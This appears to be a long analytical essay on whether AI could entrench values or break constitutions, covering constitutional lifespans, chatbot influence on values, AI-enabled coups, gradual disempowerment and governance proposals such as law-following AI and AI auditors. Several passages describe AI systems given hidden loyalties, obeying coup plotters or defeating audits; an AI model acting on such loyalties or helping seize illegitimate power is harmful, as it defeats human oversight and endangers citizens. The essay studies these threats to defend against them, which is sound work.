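The figure rests on a series of judgements. The first is that AGI will probably arrive this century. In August 2025 MacAskill cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will cause explosive technological and industrial growth. He then expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead of the rest, because accelerating growth turns a small lead into a decisive one. No calculation connects these steps to the figure of a third, so someone who accepted all of them could still estimate a tenth or a half.

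The last step in the argument is that people with the power to entrench themselves will use it. MacAskill cites many historical examples. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass, which Elizabeth I outlawed a few years later. Pol Pot reportedly told his party in 1978 to purify itself, and in January 1979 Vietnamese troops drove him from power. These cases show that rulers often try to make their values permanent, but apart from the crusade against the Cathars, they mostly show rulers failing. MacAskill's argument requires only that rulers try, because he argues that AI would enable them to succeed.

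Tyrants wouldn't be the only ones to attempt lock-in. A liberal government that could bind its successors might think it reckless to leave open any chance of a fascist takeover, and a fascist government would reason the same way about liberals. This fear of rivals is the best reason to expect somebody to try, since people don't have to be unusually wicked to act on it.

### How long constitutions have lasted

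The best data on how well people bind their successors come from written constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006 and found 792 new constitutional systems. About 7% end within two years, half are likely to end within 18, and only 19% last 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at nineteen years. The news site The Local cites a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of some 900 national constitutions lasted 100 years. Sweden's lasted 165 years, until it was replaced in 1974.

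Elkins and colleagues found that 19% of constitutions survive to age 50. If constitutions had a median life of 18 years and a constant risk of death, about 3.8% a year, 15% would survive that long, so age has protected them only a little. At the same constant risk, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about one in 50 quadrillion. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk was highest at around ages 10 and 35, with no sign of constitutions becoming secure until almost 50. Average lifespans have also shortened, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since. None of this suggests that the risk falls fast enough with age for a constitution to last indefinitely.

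Whether the record applies to AGI-based institutions depends on why constitutions fail. Elkins and colleagues trace most failures to an executive who wants more power than the text allows. A war or coup often creates the opportunity. The executive then has to guess whether anyone will resist. Citizens and officials would do better if they all resisted together, but each does worst by resisting alone, so they often give in. A written text helps by making it obvious to everyone at once that the executive has broken the rules.

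Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. He annulled it in 1937, and few people were ready to defend a three-year-old document. Mexico's limit of one presidential term, in force since 1917, has held because the constitution is highly respected.

An AGI that enforced a constitution would change this step. Robot police would not have to guess whether other robot police would disobey an unlawful order. The high failure rate of past constitutions is therefore poor evidence that a finished AGI-based institution would fail. It is better evidence about the years before the institution is finished, when generals and officials can still hesitate, defect or side with the president. If a government needed twenty years to build the enforcing AGI, it would rely on an ordinary constitution in the meantime, and about half of those last less than twenty years.

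The evidence on flexibility is harder to apply to AGI. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, while one that is hard to amend has a 13% chance. Their statistical model holds other conditions equal, but countries that choose easy amendment may differ in ways it misses. Still, the explanation is plausible. When people can't legally change an outdated rule, they replace the whole document. Constitutions can contain many rules that are likely to become outdated. Germany's 1871 constitution, for example, gave 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. If an AGI prevented people from replacing a rigid constitution, rigidity would no longer shorten its life, and people would remain bound by such rules after they became outdated.

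The lifespan of a constitution is also a poor measure of how long values last. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844 while its government stayed authoritarian, whereas Colombia went through several changes of regime under a single text. Some doctrines and regimes have lasted far longer than any written constitution. The Venetian Republic lasted about a thousand years before Napoleon ended it in 1797. China examined its officials on the Confucian classics, with interruptions, from the seventh century until 1905. But in the fourteenth century the state adopted Zhu Xi's commentaries as the standard interpretation, so candidates in 1800 were learning a different Confucianism from those of 700.

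These examples show that institutions can last for many centuries without help from machines. They also show the limits that Finnveden and colleagues say AGI could remove, since the Chinese state could not ask Confucius what he had meant, and Venice could not defeat Napoleon. No institution in history has escaped both limits, so we can't learn from history how long one that did would last.

### Do chatbots narrow people's values?

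Values could also become entrenched gradually, without any constitution, if people and AI systems kept repeating one another's opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea furthest. It uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle, which is a much weaker condition than millions of years of stability.

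In their model, one chatbot and N − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements and reports a belief to the chatbot, which combines the reports and sends the result back. The users treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the chatbot earlier, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. The group fails to settle on the true value if

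(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from users to the chatbot and back. When this factor exceeds 1, the confidence fed back grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so errors in the early measurements are never corrected. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 once both weights exceed 0.1.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the group almost never settles exactly on the truth, and even a tiny error would count as a miss. It also assumes that users never talk to each other or notice that the AI is echoing their views. With millions of users and fixed trust weights, even slight trust would pass the threshold, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each voice less as a group grows. They add that fact-checking, and abilities that AI acquires without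 human data, would work against lock-in.

They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on a political or social topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics tested, the opinions clustered near one extreme. This illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about people, because the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority.

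Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. They then looked for sudden changes in trend when the site hosting the chats switched to a new version of a model, on the theory that each version had learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, variety turned downwards after all three switches they could test.

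A further test tracked individual heavy users and controlled for language, date and other differences. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). For these three measures, each update's estimated effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation of the variation left unexplained by the controls.

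The effect is small and may have another explanation. A new version can change what people find the chatbot useful for, and they may then ask about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials.

Studies from 2026 test separate parts of the loop. They provide good evidence that AI systems express a narrower range of views than people do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that language models' value profiles cluster more tightly than those of any human population in the study. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and AI contributions to 195 New York Times debates and found that 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, versus 3.4% of the AI's.

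It is less clear whether the narrowness spreads to users. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything, while others read fixed AI-generated text. Relative to the fixed text, the conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, and participants' values had not detectably converged.

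Chatbots instructed to take a side had longer-lasting effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from fixed rules or from consequences. Right afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their attachment to consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

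*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found changes that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. The study had only 53 participants, and its chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Ratings also tend to move this way by chance when people repeat a test, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out that explanation.

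Groups may also converge more. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion brought a group's most extreme members closer together in every condition, and most when they had prepared with an AI. But preparing with an AI did not change people's opinions more overall than the other kinds of preparation, and moving closer after a discussion may just be compromise. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only networks lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed networks of people and AI kept more of it.

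The longest follow-up in any of these experiments was two weeks, so we can't infer from them how stable values would be over a century. They are more relevant to which values people would hold when somebody writes the first AI-enforced constitution. A shift that fades after one conversation might persist if people had a similar conversation every day, but none of the experiments tested that. The contrast between neutral and partisan chatbots also suggests that who writes a chatbot's instructions matters a great deal.

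### Which actions would make lock-in better?

Schwitzgebel's scepticism is hardest to answer here. If the stakes were large enough, action would be justified even if it made good outcomes only very slightly more likely than bad ones, but he denies that anyone can justifiably claim even that about effects a billion years ahead.

Elkins and colleagues' findings show how hard it can be to work out whether a reform makes lock-in more or less likely. Someone who feared that a bad constitution would become permanent might campaign for an easy amendment procedure, but in the past such procedures have made constitutions last longer. That may still be what the campaigner wants, because the constitution survives by letting its contents change. But presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia have also used amendments to lift their own term limits, so a procedure that lets a society correct a mistake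 could also let a ruler remove the last obstacle to staying in power.

The case is clearer for stopping one person from seizing control of the world. MacAskill's reasons for expecting such a person to have worse values than average are plausible, and a dictatorship would be bad for people alive now even if its effects eventually faded, so preventing one is worthwhile even without a billion-year forecast. There is no similar support for favouring one great power over another or slowing longevity research. Immortal rulers might become wiser or more stubborn over the centuries, and there is no direct evidence either way.

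## Why might present constitutions fail once AI runs the state and the economy?

A written constitution is the usual protection against a dictator, but a document can't stop a president who has the army's support. A constitution is called self-enforcing when people in power obey it because they would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. They would usually lose because other people can refuse them money, work or obedience. If AI could supply all three, rulers might no longer have these reasons to obey the constitution, even if its text stayed the same.

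### England after 1688

The standard example of a self-enforcing constitution comes from North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*. The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, were bad at keeping promises. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, which the lenders got back only in 1628. A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay, but he cares little about his future credit when he may lose a war and his throne. Kings also broke their word when they found another source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

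In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne to William III and Mary II. North and Weingast argue that the arrangements that followed were self-enforcing for two reasons. The king's opponents had already dethroned Charles I and James II, so William had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to govern and fight a major war against France, so he had less reason to take money by force. Lenders seem to have trusted the arrangement. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

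Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, measured how much the Crown depended on Parliament. He divided each monarch's annual income into a permanent part, P, and a part that Parliament could end after n years, T. With a discount rate r, the strength of Parliament's threat as a share of total income is

T ÷ [(1 + r)ⁿ × (P + T)].

William and Mary had about £0.7 million a year in permanent income and £2.2 million a year that Parliament could end within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, Parliament could cut off 69% of the present value of their future income. For James II, who received most of his revenue for life, the share was 7%. Parliament could have lost this advantage without any change in the law. If William had also owned an asset that earned £26 million a year, about nine times his actual revenue, the share would have fallen to 7%.

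According to Pincus and Robinson in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, James II planned to draw a permanent revenue from a centralised empire in America and India, with little oversight from Parliament. They agree with North and Weingast that 1688 was a turning point but deny that new laws made the difference. A fourteenth-century statute already required annual parliaments, and in 1644 Parliament had set up a committee to audit accounts. They credit Parliament's new power to enforce such rules, which it gained after trade had enriched merchants and townspeople. Cox partly disagrees, because he thinks the short time limits on taxes were new and crucial.

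Other economic historians doubt that 1688 mattered much, since interest rates did not drop straight away. Pincus and Robinson reply that lenders had been rationing credit to the Stuarts, so greater trust would have brought larger loans rather than lower rates. Their account is more worrying for present constitutions, because if old laws gained force when power moved towards Parliament, they could lose it again if power moved away.

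*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* argues that a self-enforcing constitution must set clear public limits on the ruler, benefit both ruler and citizens, and serve all the politically important groups. AI could weaken the last two conditions even if the limits stayed clear. A ruler who no longer needed the citizens would gain less from the constitution, and ordinary citizens might no longer count as politically important. Most English people were not politically important in this sense in 1689, when Parliament represented the wealthy.

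### Checks that depend on human labour

Soldiers are the most obvious check. North and Weingast think the opponents of Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. The Bill of Rights of 1689 therefore forbade a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Cox points out that a king who planned to crush Parliament would then have to break the law early, which would give his opponents time to organise.

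Modern democracies keep large standing armies and rely partly on soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers have often fired on civilians, so *Liberty by Design*, an online book about democracy and AI, is too optimistic in claiming that most never would. Still, a general planning a coup can't be sure who will obey. Suppose he needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting him. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If he needs only five officers, the chance is 59%, and with only one it is 90%.

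In practice, whether one soldier refuses an order depends on whether others do, because soldiers, like the citizens and officials in Elkins and colleagues' account, are reluctant to resist alone. An army may therefore obey or refuse as a whole. Machines controlled only by the general would remove the uncertainty about which will happen.

Civil servants can resign, leak documents or apply a harsh rule gently. Automating their work would remove these checks. It would also remove bribery and petty spite, so some citizens would be better off. But whoever controlled the system could carry out an unlawful policy everywhere at once, with no official in a position to object. North and Weingast note that Parliament did not start behaving like the Stuarts after 1688 partly because the old apparatus for enforcing royal demands had been destroyed in 1641. Many interests would have opposed rebuilding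 it. AI would make such an apparatus cheap to build, and governments would have respectable reasons to want one.

Workers can check those in power by striking, but during the transition to AI this check may seem stronger than it is. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) illustrates a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If bargaining power followed wages, unions might look strongest shortly before they lost their power.

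Taxpayers matter to a government because it needs them to be productive. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical argument that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Wages make up about 60% of American national income. If AI produced most output instead, a government could neglect its citizens' education and health at little cost to its revenue. If private companies owned the AI, the government would still need their cooperation. The companies would hold much the same position as the wealthy men in Parliament in 1689, and they might use that position to protect their own property rather than everyone's rights.

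### A sudden seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the faster way constitutions could fail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought's summary lists three dangers. AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader rather than to an institution. They could also have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, perhaps put there by an engineer or executive before the army bought the systems. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

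In each case, the plotters would need far fewer human accomplices. They would also need the AI systems to obey them, so better alignment techniques could make a coup easier unless combined with rules about whom the systems obey.

AI could also help those trying to prevent a coup. *Liberty by Design* argues that it would let legislatures and courts extend their oversight while people stayed in charge. A parliamentary committee with AI auditors might be able to read every order the defence ministry issued, which no committee can do now. But finding an unlawful order doesn't stop it. Chief Justice Coke ruled against James I and lost his job. Judges had more protection after 1688 because the king could no longer dismiss them at will. AI auditors would similarly need access that the president could not cut off, and the machines that carried out orders would have to obey a court that ruled against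 the president.

### A slow loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe how constitutions could fail without anyone plotting against them. Companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do, and governments automate because rival states do. Politicians first ask AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, then rely on them to write laws and interpret existing ones. People still vote, but their votes have less and less effect. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

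Kulveit and colleagues accept that citizens might remain rich and keep their votes for a time. They call this relative disempowerment, because people would live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. They count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall below today's, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends, though "catastrophe" is a strong word for a prosperous future. Their more alarming case is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

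Wealth might not prevent people from losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting out strong. The example is less frightening because many aristocratic families kept their estates for generations afterwards, but they did so in a country whose courts and police still protected property.

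The government could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may weaken citizens further. People who once paid for the state would now depend on it, and officials could threaten to stop paying them. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they depend heavily on the state and politicians still work hard to win their votes. But those votes matter because soldiers and officials accept election results. If machines carried out the government's orders, the power of a vote would depend largely on whether the machines obeyed the winner.

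Competition between states may not protect constitutions. In the past, states with educated workers and motivated soldiers had an advantage. If AI does both jobs better than people, the same competition will reward governments that replace them. Forethought argues that no single country should dominate after AGI, since even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed human labour. Rival powers could prevent one country from ruling the world, but each might still become a dictatorship.

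It is unclear how fast this could happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while machines still needed human supervisors, those supervisors would keep some bargaining power. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts that people's capacity to govern would decline irreversibly in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard remedies. These figures deserve little weight because they come from a simulation, not data about real governments.

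### How the two routes differ

| | Sudden seizure | Slow loss |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | A leader or small group | Many firms, officials and voters, none of whom intends it |
| What AI must do | Obey the plotters and replace their accomplices | Do most jobs better or more cheaply than people |
| Likely warning signs | Secret access, hidden loyalties, unlawful orders | A rising AI share of output, laws that people can't understand |
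| Main remedies | Systems that refuse to help with coups, several suppliers of military AI, limits on executives' access | Human control of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, better ways for citizens to take part |

The remedies for a coup are more definite than those for gradual disempowerment. An army can test its AI systems for hidden loyalties and buy them from several companies. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because a country that gave up AI's economic benefits could fall behind others that did not.

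The remedies can also work against each other. A government with enough power to tax and restrain the largest AI companies is a more attractive target for a coup. Dividing AI among several companies and branches of government makes a coup harder, but those companies and branches may then compete to automate faster.

The two routes could also combine. A country might spend twenty years automating its army and civil service for ordinary reasons, under leaders who respected the law. A later president could then seize power with little resistance, because hardly anyone would be left whose refusal could prevent it. This seems at least as likely as either route alone, and it means a government's good intentions are a poor reason to postpone safeguards.

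### Evidence from oil states

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax participate less in politics, and that a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. They use these states as an illustration and do not test the argument across countries.

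Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, whereas Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil in 1969. One possible explanation is that strong institutions survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives, which would be good news for established democracies. But Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it had oil, so it is weak evidence that oil causes autocracy. Norway is an equally weak test of what AI would do, because it still taxes its workers and relies on human soldiers and officials. Even the richest oil states, which may not need most people's taxes, still need people for those jobs.

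## What constitutional rules have been proposed for such a society?

If rulers no longer need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, something else has to deter them from breaking the rules. In the proposals, the word "constitution" has three different meanings.

"Constitution" ordinarily means the basic law of a society, but AI companies also use the word for a document that describes how a model should behave. Anthropic has written one for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. As Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues explain in *Living constitutions* (2026), a developer can train a model on answers revised to fit the document, then use the document instead of human ratings to score new answers. "Constitution" can also mean the rules that bind the company itself, such as its charter and the powers of its board.

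The rules for AI models, companies and countries differ most in who can change them. Anthropic can rewrite Claude's instructions whenever it likes. Changing a company's charter usually requires the consent of directors and shareholders, and changing a country's basic law usually requires more than an ordinary vote in parliament. A model can therefore have admirable principles even if nobody can restrain the company that owns it and the country's president ignores the courts.

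### Hall's critique of Anthropic

Anthropic published a revised constitution for Claude in January 2026. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) praised it as thoughtful but denied that it was a constitution. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, helped Meta design outside oversight of its content moderation. Meta competes with Anthropic and still pays him as an adviser.

Hall distinguishes three kinds of dictatorship that AI might create. A company could become too powerful to regulate, a government could use AI to make opposition impossible, or an AI system could itself rule. Anthropic tried to guard against all three by telling Claude to accept human oversight and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces these instructions, and it could retrain Claude to approve of whatever Anthropic does. Hall compares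 the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who opposed torture and corresponded with Voltaire. Frederick left no institution that could hold his successors to his values, and in 1806 Napoleon broke the Prussian state within weeks.

As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only job would be to prevent these dictatorships. A contract would guarantee it access to safety tests, deployment decisions and internal discussions. A board vote or a formal petition by employees could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review. If Anthropic would not grant that power, the board should at least be free to warn the public. Hall thinks an independent trust or an insurer with audit rights could enforce the contract instead of a government, provided that Anthropic could not dismiss the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone.

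Hall argues that new checks on a company must exist before it has AGI, because it might then outwit its regulators and outcompete its rivals. This is his reply to the objection that companies already answer to directors, shareholders and markets, which are thought good enough for drug makers and nuclear operators. To those who say that restraint is the government's job, he replies that companies often regulate themselves and that nothing stops Anthropic from starting. Another objection is that a company that restrains itself may lose to one that doesn't. Hall thinks good checks might attract researchers who fear a dictatorship. Anthropic could also promise to accept outside review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same, as states do in arms control.

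A 90-day delay may set a company back further than Hall allows. If AI research were running ten times faster than now, the company would lose about two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and would be correspondingly more tempted to break the contract. A company planning to seize power could also use its best model privately without releasing it, so the power to delay would have to cover internal use as well as sales. Hall leaves open who would appoint the board, which matters as much as the board's powers.

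### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic had a different safeguard in place when it went public in November 2026, and had begun building it before Hall wrote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of its directors. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board.

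The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depended on filling every seat it controlled. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven seats in early October. The trust could fill four but had left one vacant, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held one of the others and could break a tie.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed later that month, describes how the company divides control between the trust and the founders. The trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. The seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees get shares that carry votes on only a few matters.

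People who bought shares when trading began on 19 November therefore cannot outvote the founders, even if they all vote together. Hall had asked what would happen to Anthropic's values after a stock market listing or a hostile takeover. The new structure makes a hostile takeover very hard, but it relies heavily on the founders' good intentions, a weakness it shares with Frederick's Prussia. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

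In June, before the founders' share existed, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the trust meets Hall's requirement that a company be unable to dismiss its own enforcer.

Legal power can also fail in practice. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Hall's plan counts on employees to petition for caution, but at OpenAI they used their power to defeat the board.

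On slowing development, Anthropic has come close to Hall's idea of a conditional promise. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, though it will admit outside evaluators whether or not others do.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Rules for one company do little to restrain a government with an automated army. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI" in 2025 to address that problem. They want AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, to obey the law and refuse illegal orders from their employers. Language models can already read statutes, so engineers would not have to translate them into code. The law could also place duties on AI agents directly. Forethought recommends a similar rule to protect against coups.

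If the president ordered such machines to clear a square and the supreme court forbade it, they would treat the ruling as law and refuse the order. Unlike the AGI enforcing the constitution that MacAskill describes, they would not stop anyone else from clearing the square, and parliament could still change the law they followed.

However, laws rarely settle every case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models already work much as judges do. A judge looks for patterns in statutes and earlier rulings, then weighs justice and policy if those patterns support more than one answer. A model draws on patterns in its training data, and its developers add principles to guide its choice among plausible answers. Each robot in a law-following army would in effect be a judge. Human judges disagree with one another and hear appeals, but copies of one model would probably all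 make the same mistake at once. The robots could refer doubtful orders to a human court, but if a mob were already breaking into parliament, waiting for a ruling would in effect be a decision not to stop it.

A president could defeat law-following AI by changing the law. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament, and law-following AI might then have obeyed the cabinet. Someone with access to the training process could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty. Enforcement would have to begin before the state bought the systems. A statute could require them to pass independent tests before ministries used them, and could require a court's consent before anyone retrained them.

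### AI for parliaments and courts

*Liberty by Design* proposes using AI to help legislatures and courts check the executive well enough to withstand even the election of a would-be tyrant. If a ministry issues 100,000 orders a day and a parliamentary committee can check only a random 2,000, an unlawful order has a 98% chance of escaping notice. AI auditors could check all 100,000 and pass a few dozen to the committee's staff.

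Auditors could also catch plans that law-following machines would miss. A minister preparing a coup could divide the work into tasks that each look lawful, such as moving a battalion, servicing a telephone exchange and changing a guard rota. An auditor could see the pattern across these tasks even though each machine would see only its own. Auditors can't stop the plans they find, so the two proposals work best together. Auditors detect the plan, a court forbids it, and machines that obey the court refuse to carry it out.

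The executive could defeat the auditors by withholding records or by running stronger AI than parliament can afford. A parliament controlled by the president's party might never request an audit. If one company supplied AI to both the ministry and the committee, a single hidden loyalty in that AI could defeat the audit. To be enforceable, the law would have to guarantee the auditors' budget and access, and let opposition parties start an audit.

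### Voting and deliberation

These checks would protect a legislature's power without making the legislature more representative. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that most elections represent voters badly. Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose 40% of voters support A, 35% support B and 25% support C, and the supporters of B and C all dislike A. A wins, although 60% would prefer B to A.

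Under approval voting, people can vote for as many candidates as they like, so B would win with 60% if C's supporters also approved of B. The Schulze method compares candidates in pairs using ranked ballots, and elects anyone who beats every rival. B would also win under this method if A's supporters preferred B to C.

MacAskill also favours choosing some decision-makers by lot and having citizens study an issue together before they decide it. AI could brief voters, let them express more detailed preferences and simulate different voting rules before a new institution adopts one. He knows of no major institution that has made much use of decades of research on voting. Incumbents won under the existing rule, so they have little reason to want another and can defeat reform. Better advice from AI won't change that incentive, so founders of new institutions have the best chance of adopting a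 different rule. An electoral court could enforce the new rule, but only if the state's machines obeyed the winner it declared.

Beltoft and colleagues propose that a country's citizens draft and revise the document used to train a national AI model, using Denmark as their example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or intentionally left open. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement over it persisted after informed discussion, belonged to a group and not just to individuals, and concerned values instead of facts. The document would include the minority's wording beside the majority's. The same body would draft both, because a separate body might write the minority's version badly. The record would also show whether one group lost at every revision.

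In Beltoft and colleagues' simulation, the document remained stable with half the citizens acting in bad faith, provided that people of good intent held 75% of the committee's seats. The result depends mostly on that condition, so anyone who wanted to capture the document would aim for the committee. Beltoft and colleagues concede that whoever designs the selection process makes choices that nobody has voted on. The committee would also need some way to make the developer train the model on the agreed text.

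### The board of a superintelligence project

If one project built superintelligence well before anyone else, it could make all these arrangements irrelevant. Its board might become a government in effect, even if no member wanted it to. Forethought argues that the board would by default have the final say over the system, including unclear cases and amendments to the system's constitution, and in an economy run by AI this authority would cover most of what governments now decide. The board could hand its power to elected leaders, but it would still choose whether to do so and who received it.

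MacAskill therefore prefers a multilateral project, even one limited to the United States and a few allies, or a national project with power spread widely inside the country. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control parts of the chip supply chain that are slow to replace, and he expects this to give them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. He also argues that sharing is in America's interest, because a guaranteed 80% of a very large total is better than an 80% chance of all of it. The expected share is the same, so the argument works only if the last fifth is worth less than an average fifth. This assumption is plausible for living standards but less so for military power.

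Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, proposed an alternative in 2025 called Open Global Investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors anywhere could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and commit to not expropriating foreign owners. Bostrom considers the model imperfect but more practical than a new international body if AGI comes soon.

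| | Multilateral project | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | Member governments, under a treaty | Directors and shareholders, under the host country's law |
| How other countries join | They negotiate membership | They or their citizens buy shares |
| Who is left out | Countries that are not members | People and countries too poor to invest |
| Who could defeat it | A member that seizes the data centres | A host government that expropriates foreigners, or founders who keep voting control |
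| What would enforce it | Members' control of chips and data centres | Courts, and the host's wish to keep investors |

Bostrom's model would be quicker to start, since the companies and stock markets already exist. But a company can share its profits widely without sharing control. After Anthropic's flotation, for example, a foreign pension fund can own part of the company and have almost no say over whom Claude obeys. If the project's board became a government in effect, foreign shareholders would receive a share of its profits but have almost no say in how it governed. A multilateral project would at least give other governments a formal say, though it might not give their citizens one.

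### Votes for AI systems

All these proposals assume that only people are citizens. Forethought warns that if AI systems had equal political rights, they would soon hold nearly all the votes. If a million AI systems could vote and their number grew 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated for AI workers, they would outnumber eight billion people in less than three years. MacAskill doesn't claim to know what rights AI systems should have. Giving them too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control, but companies that profit from owning AI systems have a motive to train them never to ask for any.

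Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that political standing does not require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Most philosophers who discuss the moral standing of AI focus on sentience. *Artificial Persons* instead starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counts anyone with two capacities as a full and equal member of society. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires feelings, so an AI system with no inner life could be a person in Rawls's sense. They don't think current systems have these capacities, and they expect future systems to have them only if developers deliberately build them in.

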